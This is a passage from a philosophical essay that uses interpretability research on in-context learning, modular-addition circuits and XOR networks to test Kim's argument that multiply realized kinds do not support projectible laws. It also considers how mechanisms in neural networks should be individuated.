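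Matching the answers of a regression formula is also weak evidence about mechanism, because many procedures could compute the same function. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) summarizes experiments by Raventós and colleagues in which transformers trained on many regression tasks approached the predictions of ridge regression, the best method for those tasks. Transformers trained on few tasks computed a different function, behaving as if they were choosing among their training tasks.

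### Learning in context without attention

All these mechanisms use attention, but in-context learning does not require it. In *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of chemicals that react until their concentrations settle. Each input contains several items and a query that copies one of them, and the network has to indicate which item the query matches. To test for in-context learning, they gave the trained networks items from classes that had not occurred in training, and the networks got close to 100% of these right.

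Each reaction has a learned vector that specifies how much each number in the input speeds it up or slows it down. Training arranges these vectors so that the network produces one pattern of concentrations whenever the query matches the first item and a different pattern whenever it matches the second. Floyd and colleagues call this subspace projection, because the inputs in which the query matches a given item form a subspace, a flat region within the space of all inputs. No part of the network compares the query with one item at a time, as attention does.

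When the two items are single numbers, the network must separate four cases, because the query may match the first or the second item and may be the larger or the smaller number. A network with two chemicals has only two learned vectors, and its accuracy stalled at about 50%. It succeeded when Floyd and colleagues trained it only on cases where the query was the larger number. A network with three chemicals has six vectors, which is enough for all four cases.

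Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on a very similar task. The input lists items with labels, and the network must give the label of a repeated item. These transformers solve the task with an induction head. The first layer copies each item to the label that follows it, and the second finds the label whose item matches the query. The chemical networks do nearly the same job without this matching step, so the two kinds of network are another case of the type Kim had in mind, and their mechanisms have very little in common.

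### Training on many tasks

Many studies find that networks learn to handle new tasks only if they train on enough different ones. Gibson's transformers show this pattern, as do those that Raventós and colleagues trained on regression. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that this threshold remains when the training tasks resemble one another in systematic ways, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks appear in the test.

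The number of tasks is only one measure of diversity. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard and colleagues represented each regression task as a point on a sphere and drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole. The transformers handled tasks near the opposite pole only if the cap extended to about 120° from its center, regardless of the sphere's dimension. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that diversity also speeds up training, because a network first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences more quickly.

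Other mechanisms show the same dependence on diversity. Gibson's averaging circuit, trained by itself, memorized when there were few chains and generalized when there were many. The chemical networks also memorized when they trained on few classes with little variation. Their accuracy was then high on new samples from familiar classes and low on new classes. But when Floyd and colleagues used only 250 training samples, adding classes reduced accuracy on familiar classes without improving it on new ones. A more careful generalization about in-context learners would therefore require enough samples as well as enough tasks.

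A plausible common cause is that storing a few tasks is easy and gives the lowest error in training, whereas storing thousands takes more time and space. This applies to any learner with limited capacity, whatever its mechanism, but not to a system that never trained, such as the small transformer whose weights Gao and Gao set by hand so that it labels new inputs from examples in its prompt. As with the waves in networks that add, the projection covers systems with a certain history of learning.

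The size of the threshold does not carry over. Gibson and colleagues raised theirs from about 94 chains to about ten times that number by changing how fast one of the circuits learned.

### Learning that fades

In 2023 Singh and colleagues found that a transformer can learn to use its context and later stop doing so. According to *Softmax ≥ Linear*, this happens when a network can solve a task either from the context or from memory. The network uses the context first and then gradually switches to memory. In most of that paper's experiments, every context had new classes, which would mean more than 400 million sets of classes in a run of 200,000 batches. No network of the size used could store them all, so the networks could not switch to memory.

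Gibson's transformers showed the same switch when the number of chains, K, was between about 94 and 7,000. The time before the switch was proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)². By this formula alone, a network with 4,000 chains would generalize for four times as long as one with 1,000, and a network with 6,000 chains for 36 times as long.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the switch in transformers trained on three other tasks: linear regression, classification, and estimating the proportions of colors in an urn from a list of balls drawn from it. The last task requires only counting, so a head that matches the current ball with earlier ones would not help. The switch therefore seems not to depend on induction heads.

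*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (November 2026) proposes that in-context learning fades for a reason that doesn't involve circuits. According to the paper, the generalizing solution is close to a simplified version of the memorizing solution. A learner gradually approaching the memorizing solution picks up its simplest parts first, and at that stage it happens to generalize. The theory describes learners with fixed features, but transformers, which learn their own, arrive at the same simplified solution. If this is right, in-context learning should also fade in new designs that train long enough on a limited set of tasks they can store.

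It is less clear whether the switch to memorizing can be put off forever. Gibson and colleagues infer that it never happens above a specific number of chains. Raventós and colleagues held that transformers trained on many tasks keep getting closer to generalizing as training continues, but Wurgaft and colleagues saw such transformers drift slowly toward memorizing.

### Predicting the strategy from outside

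Wurgaft and colleagues also proposed a formula for which strategy a network will follow. It treats training as a choice between a memorizing strategy, which has a lower error on the training tasks, and a generalizing strategy, which is simpler:

log odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) × L − C

Here *N* is the amount of training, *L* is how much lower the memorizing strategy's error is, and *C* is how much more complex that strategy is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by writing each strategy as a computer program and compressing the program together with its data. The constants α and γ, and a third constant that adjusts *C*, come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

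Early in training *N* is small, so *C* outweighs the first term and the network generalizes. As *N* grows, the first term overtakes *C* and the network starts to memorize. With more tasks, the memorizing program has more to store, which makes *C* larger and delays the switch. The delay grows faster than *C*. If α were 0.5, doubling *C* would quadruple the delay. When memorizing hardly reduces the error, *L* is close to zero and the network may never switch.

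The network's prediction should then be an average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by these odds. Across 72 combinations of task and network design, this average matched the transformers' predictions very well. In regression, for example, it accounted for 97% of the variation in them on average. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't need to examine the transformers' weights, so this is the best candidate for a law about in-context learners that doesn't refer to their mechanisms.

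However, they tested only transformers, and the constant that adjusts complexity changed with the width of the hidden layers. Gibson's experiments also suggest that mechanisms can matter. Slowing the induction head's learning raised the threshold without changing the error or complexity of any strategy. The formula could fit this result only with new constants. Near the threshold, some networks soon formed an induction head, while others that differed only in their seeds still had none after 50,000 steps. A formula that depends only on the tasks and the amount of training predicts the same outcome for all of these networks. Fodor could treat the networks without an induction head as exceptions, which the race between the circuits explains.

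### From A > B and B > C to A > C

Some findings carry over much less well. If A is larger than B, and B is larger than C, then A is larger than C. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, tested whether small transformers draw this conclusion. They ranked seven images from A to G. In the in-context version, the input gave the order of each of the six neighboring pairs, in both directions, and then asked about a pair. The ranking changed with every input, so the network could not store it. They trained networks in four ways and tested them on pairs that were not neighbors:

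| Training | Correct on pairs that are not neighbors? | More accurate when items are further apart? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed ranking, stored in the weights | Yes | Yes |
| New rankings, questions about neighbors only | Only if the pair includes A or G | No |
| New rankings, questions about all pairs | Yes | No |
| Linear regression problems, no rankings | Yes | Yes |

The networks trained only on neighbors formed induction heads, which find the relevant pair in the input and copy its label. That works perfectly for neighbors but doesn't help with other pairs, except those containing A or G, because A is always the larger item and G always the smaller. The networks trained on regression had no induction heads, and their attention was spread over many positions. Their internal activity arranged the pairs by how far apart the items were, as if each item had a place on a number line.

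A researcher who studied only the networks trained on neighbors might have concluded that in-context learners don't make this inference, and she would have been wrong about two other groups. But this failure is hard to count as support for Kim's objection, because networks that answer differently about A and C compute different functions. We also can't separate the effect of the mechanism from that of the training, since both differ between the groups.

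The last column of the table is a fairer test. The networks trained on all pairs and those trained on regression both make the inference, but only those trained on regression become more accurate with distance, as people and monkeys do. If the two groups use different mechanisms, this is the kind of failure Kim would predict.

Geerts and colleagues then tested seven large language models. They asked the models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, where "larger than" can lead back to the starting point. Every model except the smallest did better with the number line, especially when the order contradicted common knowledge, as in "a goldfish is larger than a whale". These models could evidently do the task in more than one way, and the wording of the prompt affected how well they did it.

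### Two estimates for one mechanism

Even when two networks share a mechanism, a finding about one may not hold for the other. Muşat and colleagues proved that, in their simplified transformer, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input's length. In Gibson's simplified transformer, it grows in proportion to N/log N, where *N* is the length. If the input doubles from 1,024 items to 2,048, an induction head takes four times as long to form in Muşat and colleagues' model and about 1.8 times as long in Gibson's.

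Both teams tested their results experimentally, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. The same states keep recurring in a Markov chain, and Gibson and colleagues showed that this gives the network a weak signal early in training that leads it toward an induction head. In Muşat's task, each item appears only once before the query. A law restricted to networks with induction heads would therefore still need to mention the data.

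### One algorithm in three language models

The most detailed evidence from large language models comes from Gao and Gao, who in November 2026 traced how three models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) label sentences from examples. A prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then end with an unlabeled sentence. Because these labels are made up, the models could not have memorized what they mean.

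In all three models, heads in the middle layers copy each example's class, such as "unpleasant", to the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in later layers attend to labels stored with the same class and copy them. Gao and Gao call these heads readers, and describe them as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. Other heads suppress whichever label came last. Disabling 24 of these in Qwen nearly tripled the model's average preference for the right label, but also biased the model toward the most recent label.

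The details differ between the models. When Gao and Gao changed the class of an example, twenty readers carried about 60% of the effect in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and roughly half in Llama. In Qwen and SmolLM3, later layers passed on most of what the readers retrieved, but in Llama it reached the output directly. The models also have a gate that suppresses the readers until some label has appeared twice. This gate is much weaker in Llama, which answered with a label in 67% of prompts where no label was repeated, compared with 10% for Qwen.

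Gao and Gao distinguish features that the architecture forces on a model from features that training leaves open. For instance, attention proportions add up to one, so a head that finds no match still has to attend to something, and these heads attend to the start of the prompt. Gao and Gao expect this in any transformer that does the task and would count a model without it as evidence against their account. They expect the number and positions of the heads to vary. Block draws a similar distinction between properties that come from the limits on possible designs and peculiarities of one mechanism. The forced features project to other transformers but not to in-context learners in general, since a chemical network has no attention mechanism.

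The same parts appeared in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some of the predictions Gao and Gao wrote down in advance failed. For example, they expected the total effect of the brakes to grow with every increase in model size, but it fell slightly between the two largest models. They also trained a small transformer from scratch, and it developed the same parts, though the gate appeared only when they penalized the network for retrieving a label at the wrong time. The penalty was therefore a cause of the gate, which is a reason to expect a gate in other networks trained with that penalty.

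These findings cover one task, with two labels and at most twelve examples. Ye and colleagues found that the heads that add one in Llama 2 are all in its last few layers, and that none is among the function-vector heads Todd and colleagues had identified in the same model. A language model seems to have several ways of learning in context, and which one it uses depends on what it has to learn.

### How close is the comparison with jade?

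"In-context learner" is closer to jade than "modular-addition solver" is, for two reasons. The first, which has little to do with mechanisms, is that in-context learners can differ in what they compute, while modular-addition solvers must all give the right answer to every sum. Such differences between learners account for many of the failures above, such as those with new chains or with pairs that are not neighbors. Kim's argument does not explain these failures, and a more exact description of the function would prevent them.

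The second reason remains even after we describe the function exactly. One circuit predicts an unfamiliar Markov chain by matching, and another does so by averaging. Induction heads and chemical reactions can both find the item that a query repeats. The clock and the pizza may both combine the same waves, but the mechanisms within each of these pairs share no comparable procedure. They fit Kim's premise about dissimilar realizers better than anything known about modular addition.

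Even so, "in-context learner" is more projectible than "jade". In-context learning depends on diverse training data in both of Gibson's circuits and in the chemical networks, and limited storage gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere. Kim could reply that this generalization isn't specifically about in-context learners. Gibson and colleagues note that diffusion models, which generate images, also generalize early in training and memorize later, unless the training set is too large for the model. These models need not learn from examples in their input. The group that supports the projection is therefore broader than in-context learners, and includes any system that learns from a limited set of cases and has room to store them.

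## How should mechanisms be counted, and would separate laws for each serve better?

Kim's remedy for a kind with dissimilar realizers is a separate theory for each of them. Before anyone could apply it to neural networks, she would have to say how many mechanisms there are, and that depends on how finely she describes them. Take networks that add modulo 59 by combining waves:

| What the description records | When two solvers count as alike |
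|---|---|
| Every weight | Almost never |
| Which frequencies a network uses | Only if both use the same set |
| How the phases are arranged | If both form discs, or both form tori |
| That the network combines waves | Always, for networks of this type |
| Inputs and outputs | Always, for any solver |

The most detailed description of a network, a list of its weights, is useless for induction. The neurons in a hidden layer of 256 can be renumbered in more than 10^506 ways. If each neuron's weights move with it, the network computes exactly what it did before, but the list is different. A list of frequencies is better but still too detailed for most purposes. A network that uses five of the 29 possible frequencies could have any of 118,755 sets, although a circle works the same way at every frequency. At the other extreme, a description of only the inputs and outputs doesn't distinguish between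 networks that solve the task, because it leaves out how they add.

Kim's argument fails if mechanisms are counted too finely or too coarsely. If every difference in weights made a new mechanism, the researcher could not project her deletion result even from forty-nine of her own networks to the fiftieth. If networks shared a mechanism whenever they gave the same answers, there would be no dissimilar realizers for the argument to apply to.

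### A coarse function and a fine mechanism

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that multiple realization looked common because philosophers used a broad criterion to decide that two creatures share a psychological state and a fine one to decide that their brains differ. An earlier version of the paper (Bechtel and Mundale 1997) gives the example of hunger. Humans and octopuses share it if "hunger" means whatever makes an animal look for food. But they look for different foods in different ways, so a more detailed description would separate them. When mental states and brain states are described at the same level of detail, both match under coarse descriptions and both differ under fine ones.

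Bechtel and Mundale support this by pointing to how neuroscientists work. Neuroscientists use function to draw boundaries in the brain, and they expect their maps to hold for other species. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas and used the same numbers for what he took to be the matching areas in other mammals. Researchers also average brain scans over many people, and Bechtel and Mundale point out that these averages would show nothing if people's brains did not have much in common.

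If Bechtel and Mundale are right, the premise that Kim borrowed from his opponents is false, and pain does not need a separate theory for each species. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to their paper, objects that they chose the wrong evidence, because similarities between brain structures with a common ancestor are irrelevant and only traits that evolved independently can test multiple realization. The researcher's fifty networks have a similar weakness as evidence because they all came from one training program, so a transformer and a network of chemicals make a better test.

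The charge of mismatch fits the clock and the pizza fairly well. They perform the same function if we look only at their answers. But their formulas give different logits, so if we describe what they do by their logits, their functions differ along with their mechanisms. The charge is less apt for the circuits that predict Markov chains. Saying that one circuit matches and the other averages already describes the mechanisms coarsely, and the two predict new chains about equally well, so this is multiple realization without any mismatch.

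It is also unclear what using the same grain on both sides would mean. The blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* notes that vision, color vision and trichromatic vision form an obvious series from coarse to fine, but has trouble finding a similar series for the biological realizers. Networks raise the same difficulty, because nobody has a scale for checking whether "attends to the earlier item" is as coarse as "predicts the next state". Bechtel and Mundale say that the right grain depends on the purpose of the comparison, which is more helpful than the advice to use the same grain on both sides.

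### Which differences matter?

According to Kim, the point of multiple realization is that mental properties have no matching physical properties when we individuate the physical ones "appropriately". He gives no general rule for what counts as appropriate, but his treatment of jade suggests one. We sort minerals by microstructure because it explains many of their other properties. The right level for a generalization would then be the level of whatever explains it, and two realizers would count as different only if they differ in that respect.

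This rule gives different answers for different findings about adders:

| What we want to predict | What makes the difference | How adders divide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a network survives the loss of its most important neurons | How evenly training spread the work | Networks with one algorithm can fall on both sides |
| Whether one circle is enough to add opposite numbers | Whether the phases match | Discs on one side, tori on the other |
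| Whether first-layer neurons add two waves | Gradual training from small weights | Discs and tori together |

If we call two mechanisms different whenever a finding fails to carry over, using that difference to explain the failure is circular. We can avoid this by requiring a difference we could detect before testing the new network, and preferably one we could change. Sager and colleagues' explanation of the deletion results meets this standard. They altered the weight decay for each neuron, and the computation spread across neurons as they expected.

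With this safeguard, causal relevance seems the best way to choose a level, but it gives Kim less than he wants. His account splits a mental kind into one kind for each of its physical realizers, which assumes a single number of realizers, and the table gives no such number. A theory of discs would face the same problem as a theory of solvers, because discs also differ in how they respond to the deletion. Kim could reply that each law should have its own restriction, but that would replace one science of adding networks with many overlapping classifications rather than a few separate sciences.

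### Many circuits in one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether researchers' methods can show which mechanism a network has, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

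The team tried the two usual strategies for explaining a network. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with its activity. The circuits had 45,543 complete interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

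The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, researchers change the value of a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the other strategy. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

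These numbers do not mean that an XOR network has thousands of mechanisms in Kim's sense. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A geologist would not call two stones different minerals because their crystals lay in different positions. XOR also has only four input combinations, so few cases could rule out an interpretation. When the team trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. A network that adds modulo 59 must handle 3,481 pairs, so its behavior probably rules out more explanations.

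More importantly, two different algorithms passed the test in a single network. Finding algorithm A in one network and algorithm B in another therefore does not show that the networks differ. Someone who tested the first network only for A and the second only for B would report two realizers when there might be only one.

Each of the 85 circuits is also a different way to cut down the network without losing any answers. A small network can therefore have a lot of redundancy, and different investigators could each find a working circuit and disagree about which one the network uses.

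Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. They require an explanation to match a network's activity at each layer as well as its outputs, and they hold that each network has a unique underlying explanation. This standard would exclude many rival explanations, but it also distinguishes mechanisms quite finely because it works layer by layer. Two networks that use the same method might count as different if one spreads it over two layers and the other over three.

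*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the search for one true way to divide a network into parts, and would judge each division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. Méloux and colleagues mention a case from physics that supports this view. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists don't conclude from this that a pendulum swings by two mechanisms. For Kim's purposes, two explanations of a network need to count as rivals only if they lead to different predictions.

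### Comparing networks without explaining them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to decide whether two networks work alike without first describing how either works. They define an interpretation as a description of the algorithm behind a network's behavior. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

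Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They alter components that have no effect on the task, which produces variants that should work the same way as the original network. To compare two networks, they check whether two variants of one resemble each other more than they resemble a variant of the other. Two networks resemble each other, on this measure, if a linear transformation can turn the internal activity of each into that of the other.

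If two networks work alike, one network's variants should be closer to each other than to the other network's variants only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is then 1. It falls to 0.5 if they are closer three-quarters of the time, and to 0 if they always are.

Sun and Toneva began with a task whose algorithms they knew, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that look for repeated numbers without sorting, and made 100 transformers from each. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups, so the score reflects broad similarities as well as exact matches. A graded score suits Kim's problem because projectibility also comes in degrees.

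They then tested language models on sentences such as "After Ann and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to", which should continue with "Ann". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia family of models. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Finding a method in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters therefore gives some reason to expect the same method in one with 2.8 billion. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than the other such pairs, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

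The procedure can apply a chosen standard of sameness consistently, but it doesn't settle which level of description is right. Sun and Toneva explain that the choice of alterations determines the level at which they compare networks. They also prove that without a fixed level, their notion of equivalence amounts to having the same outputs, because any two networks with the same outputs share at least the description that treats each as a black box.

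This choice would matter a lot for modular addition, which Sun and Toneva did not test. No linear transformation turns a wave at frequency 3 into a wave at frequency 17. Two networks that form discs at different frequencies would therefore probably have a congruity near 0, even though they add in the same way. The researcher could avoid this by including other frequencies among the variants, but only if she already knew that frequency makes no difference to the method.

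### A law for each mechanism

Suppose the researcher chooses a level and follows Kim's advice. She then looks for one law about networks that form discs and another about networks that form tori, instead of a single law about solvers.

She can now make predictions that she could not have made from the function alone. A disc with a single circle at frequency 17 should be least accurate on numbers that differ by 26 or 33, because these are almost opposite each other on that circle. At frequency 3, the worst differences are 10 and 49, and at frequency 44 they are 2 and 57. These are the frequencies of Model A's main circles, and Zhong and colleagues did find that its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences when they isolated one circle at a time. The predictions follow from the geometry of midpoints, so the mechanism explains the restricted law, which does not cover tori. This is a good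 example of what Kim means by local reduction.

But she has to identify the mechanism before she can use a restricted law to predict anything. For an adder, this takes more work than the test that the prediction is supposed to replace. A computer can delete a tenth of the neurons and check all 3,481 sums in moments, whereas researchers still disagree about what Model B does. Restricted laws are more useful where a direct test would be slow or expensive. If congruity proves reliable, it could reduce the work by letting her group a new network with one that somebody has already studied. She would still have to find out which components don't matter.

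Separate laws for each mechanism are also worth having only if exceptions to the general law are more common with some mechanisms than with others. Suppose that 90 of 100 solvers survive the deletion, and that 80 of the 100 form discs and 20 form tori. If all ten failures are tori, the survival rate is 100% for discs and 50% for tori, so the general figure of 90% is too low for discs and too high for tori. If eight discs and two tori fail, the rate is 90% in each group, and knowing a solver's mechanism doesn't help predict whether it will survive.

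### Mixtures and gradual change

Kim allows for alternative mechanisms within one system. This fits a brain that uses different mechanisms at different times, but not Model A, where three circles contribute to every sum.

When two inputs differ by 26, the factor that shrinks the pizza scores is 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The other two circles compensate for the first, so the whole network gets these sums right. A law about single circles is therefore false of the network, even though it is true of each circle. To predict what the network will do, the researcher also needs a law about how the circles combine. The same would apply to hybrids of clocks and pizzas, if any exist.

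As an extreme case in one of their proofs, Sun and Toneva construct a network that runs two circuits with the same outputs side by side and averages their results. Both circuits are correct descriptions of that network. They did not find this in a trained network, but it shows that a system could fall under two restricted laws at once. If the laws implied different results for a deletion, the researcher would not know which to expect.

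Mechanisms can also change. Kim recognizes that the neural basis of pain might change within one organism, so he assigns a system to a structure type *at a time*. This works for a network that generalizes early in training and memorizes later, as long as we examine it before or after the change. But some of Gibson's transformers drifted slowly from one strategy to the other. Midway, such a network doesn't clearly belong to either type, and the most accurate law would describe the proportions in which it mixes the two strategies.

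Kim also answers the problem of individual differences. He says that people are probably less alike than cars of one Chevrolet model, and that at a certain level of detail, psychological laws for humans must be statistical or allow exceptions, just as in human physiology. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the contrast with Fodor, who tolerated exceptions in the laws of the special sciences. If restricted laws also have exceptions, Kim can't reject a law about all solvers merely because some solvers break it. He has to show that the restricted laws do better, and whether they do will vary from one finding to another.

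### Keeping the function

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, defend functional kinds but also urge people to study their realizers. They distinguish two ways psychology might be independent of neuroscience. Its kinds might not be identical to any kinds of brain state, or psychologists might be able to ignore the brain in their research. They think multiple realization supports the first form of independence but gives no reason to ignore the brain.

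Their example is chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, on a screen or with coconuts in the sand. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the material of the pawns, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching can learn a lot from the pieces. Eight of them are the same size and shape, which suggests that they move the same way. This clue is useful even though a set of coconuts might not provide it.

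We defined modular addition in advance, so we can't learn what the function is by studying the circuits that compute it. Scientists had only a loose description of in-context learning, and research on mechanisms improved that description. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments on attention heads, for example, gave a reason to treat in-context learning as two abilities. McGrath and Russin expect similar improvements wherever scientists begin with only a loose description, as they do for most psychological capacities.

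None of this answers Kim's question about induction. McGrath and Russin say that abstract descriptions let us find regularities that the details would hide, but Kim disputes that such regularities carry over to a new realizer. Their argument supports a more modest use of functional kinds as a guide to which mechanisms are worth comparing, which is close to Shapiro's view of the category "eye". Kim's own remedy depends on functional kinds for this purpose, because nobody would look for separate theories of discs and tori without first noticing that both kinds of network add.

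McGrath and Russin also reply to Bechtel and Mundale, and this reply causes more trouble for Kim. An artificial network has no anatomy in common with a brain, so it can have the same "brain areas" as a person only if those areas are defined by what they do. Areas defined this way could themselves have many realizers, so saying that a network and a person share them would not rule out multiple realization.

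Researchers' names for mechanisms in networks work in much the same way. The definition of an induction head describes what the head does, and very different weights can satisfy it. So a law about networks with induction heads is still about a functional kind, though a narrower one. Kim could ask the same question about this law that he asked about pain, and he would have to keep asking it until he reached realizers that are alike in whatever explains the law.
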